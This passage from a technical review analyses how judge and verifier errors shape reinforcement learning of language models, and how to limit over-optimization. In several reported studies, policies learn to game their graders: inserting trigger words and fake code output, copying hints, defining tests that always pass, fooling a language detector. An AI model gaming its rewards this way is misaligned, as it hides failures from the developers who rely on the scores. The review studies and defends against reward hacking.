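| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicted the direction every time. The claim that noise does not change the final outcome is less certain, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

The equation also explains why the two runs with J = 0.3 differed. When the judge rejects most correct programs, few programs pass, so σ_r is small and GRPO magnifies the remaining signal. At the starting accuracy, the equation predicts that this run learns about 2.3 times as fast as the run with false acceptances. The equation does not explain how fast the model collapsed at J = −0.1. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models wrote longer programs, which hit the length limit and scored zero, and that this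 pushed J down further.

The result depends on three conditions. First, the policy must sometimes produce a correct answer, because the update can't amplify answers that are never sampled. Second, there must be no KL penalty toward the reference policy. With a penalty, training settles at an intermediate w. This w is below the reference policy's value when J is positive, but it depends on the size of J, so noise changes where training ends. Third, the judge must be equally likely to accept every wrong answer.

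### A judge with a high J that training defeats

Real judges violate that last condition. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of them. Another 5% of the policy's answers are wrong in one particular way, such as inventing a citation, and the judge accepts all of these. It rejects the remaining 45%, which are also wrong. The judge therefore accepts a tenth of all wrong answers, so J is 0.8.

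The simplest model of what happens next is replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology. Each kind of answer i, with share x_i and acceptance rate f_i, grows in proportion to how far f_i exceeds the average acceptance rate:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i(t) \propto x_i(0)\,e^{f_i t}$$

The ratio of errors that the judge always accepts to correct answers starts at 1/10 and grows in proportion to exp(0.1t), so it reaches 1 at t = 10 × ln 10, or about 23.

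| Time | Correct | Always-accepted errors | Rejected errors | Acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0.8 |
| 4.4 | 85% | 13% | 1.5% | 90% | 0 |
| 23 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 95% | −0.1 |
| 46 | 9% | 91% | under 0.1% | 99% | −0.1 |

The J threshold still holds at each moment, since correct answers stop gaining probability exactly when J reaches zero. But J now changes during training even though the judge doesn't, because the policy stops producing the wrong answers that the judge catches and is left with the ones it accepts. An estimate of J from before training is a poor predictor of where training ends, because the kind of answer with the highest acceptance rate eventually dominates, however rare it was at first.

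These shares also match the closed-form solution for the KL-penalized objective, with β = 1/t. A policy trained to that optimum would perform best with β near 0.23 and would get half its answers wrong at β = 0.043.

### Why the current probability matters

Ordinary policy-gradient training is slower to reach this outcome. For a softmax policy with a separate adjustable score, or *logit*, for each answer, the logit changes at the rate x_i(f_i − f̄). The extra factor of x_i appears because the policy learns about an answer only as often as it produces it. In the example, the logit of correct answers initially rises at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, eight times as fast as that of the always-accepted errors (0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025), even though correct answers are accepted less often.

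In a numerical solution that treats each of the three kinds as a single answer, the always-accepted errors shrink to about 1% of the total. They start to recover once the rejected answers are nearly gone, but catch up only after roughly a thousand time units. A developer would probably have stopped training by then. GRPO's division by σ_r speeds up the change in every kind of answer equally, so it does not alter the path.

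This protection fails if the correct answers are spread evenly over ten solutions. Each solution then has a probability of 0.05 and its logit rises at a rate of only 0.02, so the error that the judge always accepts gains on them from the start. The protection also disappears with updates that limit the KL divergence from the previous policy, because they lack the extra factor. Rad and colleagues show that for small steps, such updates reduce to plain replicator dynamics.

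Real policies share parameters between answers, which can help or hurt. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this case for a judge that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let g be the average gradient of the log-probability for each group of answers (correct, accepted errors or rejected) and h the share of errors among accepted answers. Under exact gradient training, h grows whenever

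$$(g_{\text{err}} - g_{\text{corr}})\cdot(g_{\text{corr}} - g_{\text{rej}}) \;+\; h\,\lVert g_{\text{err}} - g_{\text{corr}}\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones favor accepted errors even more. The second term is never negative and grows with h, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth. In small simulations, correctness rose when h started at 10%, rose and then fell when h started at 30%, and fell throughout when h started at 50%.

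Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to rules, with a judge that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong before them. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the judge rejects. If the model reproduced this mixture, J began at about 0.57, well inside the learning regime. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying a hint is probably much easier to learn than applying the rules.

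### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested which errors do this kind of damage. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add several decimal numbers, a task for which they had a perfect judge, and introduced one kind of error into the judge at a time. Unlike a random error, a systematic one depends on something in the answer, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

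The researchers sort training runs into four patterns. An ideal run has an essentially error-free judge. A delayed run lags behind the ideal one but ends close to it. In a plateau, accuracy improves but stops well short of the ideal run, and in a collapse it falls. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each model solved on a single try. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

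| What the judge gets wrong | Pattern | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ideal | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | Delayed | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | Delayed | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed equation | Delayed | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | Plateau | 69.2 | 54.3 |
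| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6 | 2.0 |

"Delayed" is a generous description of OLMo's 80.0, which was still 13.5 points short after 500 steps.

Systematic rejections did little harm because the policy could avoid them. In an extreme test, the judge rejected every answer in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words, and accuracy then rose for both. But if the judge rejects every answer in some domain, the policy has no accepted alternative to find, and training there has nothing to reinforce.

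Training plateaus when the policy learns to trigger false acceptances with almost every answer. With the 10% tolerance, the judge was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Every answer in a group then gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

To find out why "python" was so much worse than "Certainly", Egashira and colleagues calculated a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage, under the perfect judge, of answers that contain it. "Certainly" mostly appeared at the start of sound arithmetic. Models rewarded for "python" didn't just insert the word. They wrote imitation code and made up its output. The researchers then used 51 three-word phrases as triggers for OLMo, one training run per phrase. These four illustrate the pattern:

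| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that appeared alongside correct work spread and produced a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first. Phrases that appeared alongside bad work caused a collapse when they were common and tended to fade when they were rare. This fits the softmax argument, in which a rare answer gains probability slowly and the policy can learn to do without it.

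The judge's overall error rate was a poor predictor of training results. Halving the range of accepted near-misses, to cover only answers above the true value or only those below it, reduced the initial error rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. How reliably a trigger worked mattered more. When the judge accepted "python" answers only half the time, the policy did not exploit the error and training was close to ideal. At 80%, training was badly delayed but did not fully collapse. In both cases, correct answers had the higher acceptance rate because they always passed.

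Using the perfect judge at one step in ten turned plateaus into temporary delays, but only slowed the "python" collapse. Preventing that collapse took the perfect judge at every other step, and even then the trigger usually stayed in the answers, alongside correct work. Moya and colleagues used exact labels more directly, with a correction that pushes the model away from accepted answers known to be wrong. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers, their digit model ended at 95.2% correct.

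These experiments used artificial errors on one kind of arithmetic, but the same three patterns of damage also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the judge error involving that word had no effect on it. This again shows that the harm depends on the policy as well as the judge.

### Errors that training doesn't exploit

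Errors in a real test suite can be much less harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark with about three tests per task. Of the base model's programs that passed those tests, 15.3% failed a larger set of about a hundred tests per task. Five training runs used the original tests as the reward and five used the larger set, each for 400 steps.

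The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new problems the two groups finished 0.2 points apart, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger tests rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It didn't grow in two other model families.

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. On the task with the largest number of persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed wrong were different, so there was no single trick to reinforce. When correct and wrong programs both passed, they also got the same reward, so the reward did not steer the update toward the wrong ones. The initial count may also have overstated the damage. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger tests found that only 48% were wrong,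 and many of the others failed because of defects in those tests.

A developer can find such weak spots before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. The tasks where incorrect samples passed the weaker tests were largely the ones where training later rewarded failures, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### How general these findings are

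Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of judge errors in RLVR and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In most of the studies, random errors only delayed learning, whereas false acceptances that the policy could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors beyond the policy's control lowered accuracy slowly or did limited harm.

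Their review includes cases where training with an ordinary LLM judge collapsed. In one study, the judge tended to accept empty phrases that sound like the start of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Experiments with random errors only partly match the J equation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a math benchmark when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning. Studies with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training also found lasting performance losses, as the KL version of the equation predicts.

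The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few policies exceeded 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. No study had trained agents on long tasks under an imperfect judge. Gupta and Joshi also point out that there is a theory of random errors but none of exploitable errors under GRPO. Moya and colleagues fill part of this gap, but their analysis assumes exact gradients of the acceptance rate and omits GRPO's group normalization.

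### Harmless and helpful errors

The extra factor of current probability also determines which errors in a graded reward matter. In the setting Shang and colleagues analyze, an answer's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average. An overrated answer therefore does little harm over a limited period of training if its probability is close to zero or its advantage is still negative.

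Some errors even speed up learning. Suppose the best answer has a true score of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a true score of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a true score of −1. The average score is −0.62. With exact scores, the mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, so the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer first. The average then approaches 0.8, which shrinks the best answer's advantage to 0.2 while its probability is still tiny, so training stalls.

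If a judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 too, only the best answer has a positive advantage, and the policy moves straight to it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Ignoring constants, the time needed is at least π^(−14/13) with exact scores and at most π^(−1) with the error, where π is the best answer's initial probability. But if that probability is one in a million, these bounds differ by a factor of only about 3, though the true difference may be larger.

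The same stall protected correct answers in the earlier example. Correct answers were common, but the judge accepted them slightly less often than the error it always accepted, and the policy lingered on them before it found that error. Whether a stall helps or hurts depends on whether the answer the judge scores highest is really the best one.

The proof covers a linear softmax policy, in which each answer's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features, trained on a single prompt with exact gradients. It also assumes that the answers share no features. When the best and mediocre answers have similar features, learning one helps the policy learn the other, and it may not stall. When their features are opposed, the policy may never reach the best answer.

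An experiment on partial credit suggests that the effect can occur in language models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers taught it both. When the two were similarly easy, both schemes usually worked. Partial credit sometimes succeeded where all-or-nothing rewards failed. If a model almost never satisfies both constraints, an all-or-nothing reward gives it almost nothing to learn from.

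The theory can help developers choose a reward model. They usually compare reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. Shang and colleagues propose a version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the true reward. For most of the language models, the adjusted measure better predicted how much training improved the true reward.

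It was still a weak predictor of the improvement, with a rank correlation that stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to answers the policy rarely writes did not consistently help, even though errors on them are harmless according to the theory. The source of the test comparisons mattered more. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, was much less informative than accuracy on examples from the training set.

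## How hard to optimize against a biased judge

After choosing a reward model, a developer has to decide how far to train against it. Most research on this decision builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy and scored the answers with the gold model.

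### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. In each case the gold reward rose, peaked and fell, and two simple formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient, sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The researchers chose this formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n.

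Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model trained on many judge labels has α = 1.0 and β = 0.20, while one trained on a few exact labels with the same total cost has α = 0.8 and β = 0.10.

| d | KL | Equivalent n | Gain, judge-trained | Gain, exact-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 | 1.60 |
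| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 1.50 |

In this example, the judge-trained model is better below d = 2 and worse above it. A developer who plans to pick the best of 16 answers should therefore buy judge labels, and one who plans a long training run should buy exact labels.

The judge-trained curve could instead be higher at every distance, because a small exact sample causes over-optimization too. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model both labeled the comparisons and scored the results, so all the over-optimization they measured occurred with exact labels. It came from the proxies' limited size and training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Newer models need less data, but $10,000 buys only 1,000 exact labels at the price given earlier. A developer therefore has to measure both curves.

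Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop quality from declining and may have made the decline worse.

### What more labels can buy

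Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues supply one. They model the possible answers as having independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, and assume that a share p of these answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can improve on the starting policy's average reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

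The part of the proof that concerns K uses the standard inequality that, for any function f, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the starting policy. Setting f to t times the difference between the reward and its average under the starting policy limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

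The second limit comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of m Gaussian draws is at most σ√(2 log m), and setting m = 2pM gives the limit. To show that a policy can come close, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their order, and select the best suitable one. For large budgets, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2.

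They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward over n up to 8,192. A curve in √log M explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks with exact labels and 95–96% with Bradley–Terry noise. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, and √M only 80%.

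Going from 1,000 labels to 200,000 therefore raises √log M by only about a third. The increase is larger if labels on one prompt are rarely useful on another, with √log(pM) rising by about 80% at p = 0.01. The experiment also used 300 comparisons per prompt, so its smallest dataset covered two prompts, and the results may understate the value of well-chosen small samples.

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to log(pM), because there are no labels to support KL beyond that point. With 1,000 comparisons and p near 1, the limit is about 7, which corresponds to picking the best of 2,700 answers. Few developers select that hard, so the judge's bias will often set a lower limit.

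The theorem doesn't cover biased labels. It assumes that labels are either exact or have Bradley–Terry noise, which averages out. A biased judge's labels contain no information about quality that exact labels lack, so the ceiling still applies, but the proof that a policy can approach the ceiling doesn't cover this case. The experiment also used gold scores to pick each peak, and a developer with only judge labels doesn't have those scores.

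### Gaussian bias slows progress

A short calculation shows what bias does in the simplest case. Write λ for 1/β in the KL-penalized objective, so that the trained policy is proportional to π_ref exp(λr̂), where r̂ is the proxy reward. Differentiating the average true reward r with respect to λ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r,\hat r)$$

Optimizing a little harder helps exactly as long as the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated *among the current policy's answers*.

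Suppose r and r̂ are jointly Gaussian under the starting policy, with standard deviations σ and τ and correlation ρ. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(λr̂) moves its mean but leaves the variances and the correlation unchanged. The covariance therefore stays at ρστ, and the true reward rises by λρστ. The KL divergence is λ²τ²/2. Eliminating λ gives

$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

With ρ = 0.5 and K = 8, the true reward rises by 2σ. A perfect score would achieve that at K = 2, so halving the correlation quadruples the KL needed for the same gain. But as long as ρ is positive, the gain never reverses. If a judge's bonus for an irrelevant feature varies three times as much as quality does, ρ is 0.32 and training still improves the policy.

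Combining this with the result on labels gives a break-even point for heavy optimization. If 200,000 judge labels raise the ceiling by a third compared with 1,000 exact ones, that advantage disappears when the correlation between the judge's preferences and true quality is below about 0.75. The estimate is rough because it combines two idealized models.

Setting β = 0 in the best-of-n formula gives the straight line of the Gaussian case. Gao and colleagues make a similar argument about independent Gaussian noise and conclude that something else must have caused the decline they observed. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

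### Rare answers with extreme scores

A high correlation under the starting policy is no guarantee against this decline. Suppose quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a judge scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly. The remaining one contains a flaw that makes the judge give it a 10, whatever its quality. The correlation is 0.95, so the Gaussian formula predicts nearly full progress. Best-of-n selection gives a different result:

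| n | KL | Chance of selecting a flawed answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

If flawed answers were worse than average, quality would end up lower than it started. A small exact sample would probably miss the flaw, as with the invented citations in the earlier example.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

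Suppose the judge's error exceeds t with probability t⁻³. A policy that gives 1% of its probability to answers with errors above 1,000 raises the average score by more than 10, at a KL of only 0.15. Giving a probability of 1 in 100,000 to answers with errors above a million raises the average about as much, at a KL of 0.0003. By contrast, raising the average of a Gaussian score by 10 standard deviations takes a KL of 50. A KL penalty therefore barely discourages a policy from exploiting heavy-tailed errors, and the average score can rise without any improvement in the other answers.

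Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality is also light-tailed and has no upper bound.

The researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text written by a Llama model were approximately Gaussian. They also searched for inputs that received extreme scores from the larger model, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models but are weaker evidence about language-model judges, whose errors can be triggered by a single phrase. The researchers also think that real errors probably depend on quality. Scores with a fixed maximum can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but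 the example above shows that they can behave the same way over the range that optimization reaches.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the outcome depends on whether the error or true quality has the heavier tail. When quality has the heavier tail, optimization remains useful. As the error's tail grows heavier, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. The theorems they draw on cover only particular families of distributions.

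Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI because a judge leaves so many aspects of behavior unconstrained. However, they didn't measure any tails, and results from the two reward models tested so far suggest the opposite. Their advice that developers stop early and leave a margin is still sound, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

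### When the correlation breaks down

Ordinary preferences can also cause a reversal, without any rare exploit. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking as optimizing the proxy until the true reward falls below the base policy's. In its traffic example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes under normal driving, but a policy optimized for average speed earned less true reward than typical human drivers. The judge-trained policy in the first example is over-optimized from d = 2.5, but by this definition it is reward hacking only from d = 5.

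The preference for length from the earlier quadratic example produces this pattern exactly. Quality was highest at 300 words and half a point lower at 200. Suppose the starting policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and the judge simply rewards length. Optimization to a distance d then lengthens the average answer by 50√2·d words. Putting this into the quadratic gives a gain in quality of

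$$0.71\,d - 0.25\,d^2$$

which is the best-of-n formula. Quality peaks at a KL of 2, where the average answer has 300 words, and the whole gain is gone at a KL of 8. At the start, length and quality are positively correlated, so a small sample from the starting policy makes the judge appear sound. At 300 words the correlation is zero, and beyond that it is negative.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this condition to choose how hard to select. Their method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate the selection strength at which the covariance between the two scores reaches zero. For best-of-n, it solves a similar equation for n. In one test, where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, soft selection, which favors high-scoring answers but doesn't always pick them, gave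 about 10% more true reward than best-of-n when n was 50 or more.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose an answer is good only if its score falls between the 60th and 65th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer rises from 5.1% at n = 1 to 6.4% at n = 2, then falls below 2% at n = 10 and rises again to 63% at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold when quality rises and then falls as the score increases, as in the length example. A developer should still check several selection strengths before trusting a calculated optimum.

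#### Coverage

How far the sample can see depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the starting policy already produces the answers that matter. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good target policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

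Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers. C is how many times as likely an answer is under the target policy as under the starting policy, averaged over the target policy's answers. The first term falls as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely, and so can multiply the mean squared error by up to N.

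Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the best N is (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10, this gives about 22 when ε = 0.1 and 100 when ε = 0.01. More judge labels reduce ε only until the judge's bias dominates it, after which the best N stops growing. Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow as ε√N in some problems, so the second term isn't an artifact of the analysis.

### Brakes on optimization

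The KL penalty is the standard way to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked much like early stopping, because policies that had moved the same distance got the same gold reward with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

The KL penalty can also prevent useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model that learned to define its own test function that always passed. Without a penalty, 49.8% of its answers combined such a test with a wrong solution. A stronger penalty suppressed this trick but left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a penalized policy still maximizes the wrong reward, just within a smaller region.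 Several recent large training runs with rule-based rewards have dropped the penalty. Dropping it is riskier with a reward model or an LLM judge, which has more errors to exploit.

#### Changing the path of training

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize the squared length of the policy's gradient instead of the policy's distance from its starting point (the KL penalty). This steers training away from narrow spikes in the score, where a small change in the answer changes the reward sharply. In one run, a small Qwen model learned to fool an LLM judge on school math problems. The gradient grew as the exploit spread, and true accuracy collapsed. The new penalty kept the exploit from taking hold and outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments with reward models, rules and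 LLM judges.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory offers no protection against regions where the score is smooth but wrong. A steady preference for longer answers probably creates such a region, so this method works better against sudden exploits than against the stylistic biases common in LLM judges.

Other methods limit different kinds of change during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes shifts in the reward model's internal representation of the answers, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording than a penalty on every token does. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts updates to the directions taken by a clean reference run. This delayed the use of shortcuts on math tasks, but finding those directions requires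 clean training data, and the delay helps only if the developer stops training before the shortcuts appear.

#### Pessimism and ensembles

Pessimistic methods lower an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n by subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate, which should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. Developers can also train several reward models and use their disagreement. Common choices are to average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives such rules from a single principle. One formula that connects all three is

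$$r_{\text{eff}} = -\kappa \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-R/\kappa}\big]$$

where the average runs over the models' scores R. A very large κ gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores are Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the result is m − v/(2κ).

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, as within a panel of judges, doesn't reveal an error that every member shares. Reward models trained on the same judge's labels tend to share its bias, so ensembles help mainly with the random error that comes from small datasets.

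Huang and colleagues build pessimism into the penalty by replacing KL with the χ² divergence, which makes an answer's probability rise in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. In the earlier example, the starting policy gives a bad answer one time in a million and the judge overrates it by 5. At β = 0.25, that answer's share grows to more than 99% with a KL penalty but only to 0.002% with the χ² penalty. For small differences in score the two penalties act almost alike, so the protection has little effect on ordinary answers.

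The guarantee for this method doesn't get worse as N grows. In tests on school math problems, its accuracy stayed nearly level while the accuracy of best-of-N declined. The developer still has to tune β, and the guarantee depends on ε, so it allows a large shortfall when the judge's bias is large.

A cautious starting policy is a more doubtful safeguard against reward hacking. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three settings of β, then trained each version further against three reward models. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking rose from 31 at the lowest β to 146 at the highest, which is the most cautious. This is weak evidence, because they tested only three settings and the curves were erratic. They propose the policies' entropy as the cause, but it hardly differed between settings.

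#### Fresh labels

Collecting new labels during training can move the peak itself. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model on the current policy's answers before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta\, d \log k$$

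The last term is the benefit of the new labels. Nobody has shown that both assumptions hold in practice. The formula also assumes exact labels, but new labels from the same judge repeat the judge's mistakes, even as they correct the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers.

### Setting the KL budget

A KL budget applies only to the method for which the developer measured it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains that distance alone is a poor guide to risk because a policy can move far where the judge is accurate or reach an exploit after a small move. In one case Wahi cites, a rewritten prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system identified defects no more precisely than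 before.

The budget may carry over more easily between policies of different sizes. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, although they compared only those two sizes.

To set a budget, the developer can make a trial run and save checkpoints at evenly spaced values of d. Experts compare each checkpoint's answers with the starting policy's on new prompts. Taking log(w/(1 − w)) converts each win rate w into an approximate gain in reward, to which the developer fits the curve for the method in use. If K_peak is the KL at the fitted peak, a reasonable rule is

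$$K_{\text{budget}} = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 K_{\text{peak}} & \text{if the exact labels show a peak} \\ K_{\text{tested}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where K_tested is the largest KL at which the exact labels still show an improvement over the previous checkpoint. Extrapolating beyond it would assume that the judge has no errors waiting further out.

Stopping at half the peak's KL keeps 91% of the maximum gain under the best-of-n formula and 95% under the reinforcement learning formula. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so a policy reaches half the peak's KL after about 70% of the steps it takes to reach the peak. For the judge-trained model in the first example, the peak is at a KL of 6.25, so the budget is about 3.1. If the developer has overestimated the peak's KL by a factor of two, the policy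 stops exactly at the true peak. An overestimate by a factor of eight would eliminate the entire gain under best-of-n.

The margin is necessary because exact labels are scarce. The $3,000 reserved for later rounds in the earlier allocation buys 300 comparisons, or 100 for each of three checkpoints. Each win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the fitted peak will be imprecise.

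During the main run, the developer can check the covariance directly. Experts compare pairs of the current policy's answers to the same prompt, and the developer averages the preferred answer's proxy score minus the other's. The developer should stop training once this average is no longer clearly positive. Counting only how often the reward model agrees with the experts would miss a rare flaw with an extreme score. In the example with one flawed answer in 1,000, quality peaks while the reward model still ranks most pairs correctly.

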